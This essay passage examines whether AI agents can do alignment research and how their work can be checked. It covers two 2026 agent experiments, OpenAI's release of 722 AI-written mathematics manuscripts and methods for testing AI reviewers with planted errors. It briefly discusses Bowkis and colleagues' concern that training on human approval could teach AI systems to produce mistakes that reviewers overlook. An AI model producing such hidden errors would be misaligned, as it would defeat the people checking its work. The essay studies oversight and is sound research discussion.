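Codebreakers knew they had the right key when it produced readable German, and anyone could see whether astronauts returned from the moon. Alignment researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply about the powerful system.

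Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is valid. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about the argument, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record much weaker here. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual.

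He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. To evaluate the process, people could test an AI researcher on problems they can check and study whether its performance carries over to problems they can't check. His plan is to automate the experimental part of alignment research first, then use that automated labor to improve methods for evaluating the rest of the field's research.

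His milestone is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could reach it without handing over control. They could let the research continue while they examined it, and intervene only when they found a problem.

In a March 2026 note, Africa expects AI to take over well-specified work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months. He thinks AI is more limited in turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which directions matter. To test for deception, for instance, someone must define it well enough to know that the test measures the right thing. He expects AI to make this kind of work perhaps twice as productive within 18 months, but not to replace human judgment.

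Even this could make research about five times faster, by Amdahl's law, if formulating questions takes 40% of a project and becomes twice as fast while the other 60% becomes almost instant. Africa's forecast also rests largely on conversations with researchers. Three of the five research agendas he considered had not found the right precise questions, but he calls the quantitative evidence on this kind of work thin.

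Chen and colleagues argue instead that much of the work can be measured now. Deception, sycophancy and several other failures have public benchmarks, so agents can try one method after another and keep what works. They also argue that this work is safer to automate, because a method's success is judged by tests chosen in advance rather than by a person's impression.

### Two experiments with the same model

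Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the harder kind of work by giving them the main questions of two unpublished papers and asking an author of each paper to grade the results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, as did Chen and colleagues' main experiments.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Reduce one alignment failure in a small model |
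| Tasks attempted | 2 | 10 |
| Time for each | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Who or what judged the work | The original papers' authors | Benchmarks and automated audits |
| Result | Both papers rejected | Improvement on all ten failures |

Kirgis and colleagues posed two questions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the language model, plus computing for experiments. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

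The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, even though 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. But they showed poor judgment. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents ran small, weak tests, gave up their better ideas and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats.

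A second run of the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, had similar problems. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. One grader, David Africa, appears to have written the March note, so the study is not fully independent support for his forecast.

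In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. However, the full system mitigated sycophancy without solving it, closing only 23 to 29% of the gap to a perfect score in two runs.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not revise an idea after submitting it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

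They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so it does not show that the early version was nearly as well aligned overall.

The two studies are compatible. The same model did well when people had already chosen the measurement and poorly when it had to decide what would count as a convincing answer. Other differences between the studies, such as the supporting software, may also have affected the results.

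### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics has much stricter standards of proof than alignment research, but a sudden increase in results can still overwhelm the people checking them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result.

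About 42% of the 372 main results came with a proof in Lean, leaving about 216 without one. If an expert needs 40 hours to check each of these, checking them all would take one person more than four years. Mathematicians can share the work, but only a few specialists may be able to judge any one result.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts detected the error.

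Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who doubted that mathlib's reviewers would accept AI-written code, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

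Some manuscripts were also hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems and, as a journal editor, would have rejected it.

Human experts have worked through at least one major AI proof. It shows that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros in part of the region where there would be none if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on October 19 that experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

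Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. Lean also does not check whether a proof credits earlier work. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used other people's ideas without properly citing them.

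OpenAI handled its next results differently. Inc. Russia reports that the company claimed to have disproved a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and that three specialists agreed to examine the proof. Two of them had helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. In an open letter, they asked how the field should credit people who verify and explain AI discoveries. Without such credit, mathematicians have less reason to spend months on work that a company will announce as its own.

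### How far a few famous cases can be trusted

These comparisons rely on a few historical episodes, and historians are more likely to write about surges that succeeded. Suppose ten surges succeeded and ten failed, and eight in each group gave newcomers narrow jobs. Someone who studied only the successes would find narrow jobs in 80% of them and might conclude that narrow jobs caused the success, even though they were equally common among the failures.

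AI companies publish many of the measurements of their own research, just as participants wrote many of the records of OSRD, Bletchley Park and Bomber Command.

The wartime cases are also less typical because war gave managers money and conscripts, and gave reviewers a reason to cooperate. Mathematicians are under no such pressure, and after the October release the Association for Human Mathematics urged them to stop working with OpenAI.

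A good check would compare these cases with surges that failed completely, but such surges leave fewer records. Failures within the better-known episodes provide a partial check:

- De Prony's office divided the calculations successfully, but nobody printed the full tables.
- The American weather center had money, staff and a computer in 1955, but its model did not produce useful forecasts.
- The NIH doubling paid for more biomedical researchers without creating enough senior jobs for them.

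None of these failures came from an initial shortage of labor. They support the claim that a surge can fail at any stage, but they do not show which remedy would have worked.

Whole fields can also be wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who thought a substance called the ether carried light until experiments and a new theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct such a mistake, because a company could deploy a system after researchers wrongly judge it safe. Their warning is mainly about future systems, and they acknowledge that misbehavior in current ones is often easy to catch.

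### Can AI absorb its own research?

The strongest objection to using these precedents is that review was scarce in past surges because only people could do it. If AI systems can review research as fast as they produce it, the share of research that an institution uses (h in the extended formula) need not fall as volume grows. AI systems could also explain results to colleagues, as gatekeepers do.

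Mathematics offers some support for this. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, and that formalizing and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long. The automated reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also detected many of the flaws that the human graders later found.

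Someone must still check the automated judges. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but people had to compare the two to discover the mismatch. Kirgis and colleagues' automated reviewer never accepted a paper in 15 rounds, but it was tested on only two papers, both bad, so it may have recognized bad research or it may reject everything.

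Testing an AI reviewer could take much less work than reviewing every result. Suppose people plant 300 errors in a collection of studies and the AI reviewer catches them all. A reviewer that missed 1% of such errors would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time, so this reviewer's true miss rate is probably below 1%. It could then check 100,000 studies without anyone planting more errors.

But this does not cover kinds of error that people did not think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about those, because training on human approval may teach a system to produce mistakes that people overlook. A reviewer with the same training could overlook them too. Carlsmith proposes using AI labor to improve the evaluation methods step by step, which may work if the early steps are easy enough for people to check.

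How much human review is still needed therefore depends on whether AI systems' performance on questions with known answers predicts their performance on questions whose answers are unknown. Neither the historical cases nor the recent experiments settle this.

### Preparations that make sense either way

Laboratories can build collections of finished studies and planted errors on which to test AI reviewers, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. This preparation is useful whether or not AI can review its own work, because the test results show where people can safely check less and where they are still needed.

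Laboratories can also require work in a form that is easier to judge. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and could not change the description afterward. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people estimate the model's reliability. These practices take little effort and would help both human and AI reviewers.

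Africa recommends, with low confidence, building research tools now and hiring people with good judgment about research directions. Even in Chen and colleagues' more optimistic view, people still choose or build the benchmarks. An organization that waits to see whether it needs people with such judgment could face lockout.

He also advises against hiring people mainly to carry out specified experiments. Both studies support this, since the agents carried out such experiments well. But junior researchers have usually learned judgment by doing this work, so a laboratory that stops hiring people for it needs another way to train those who will judge AI's work.
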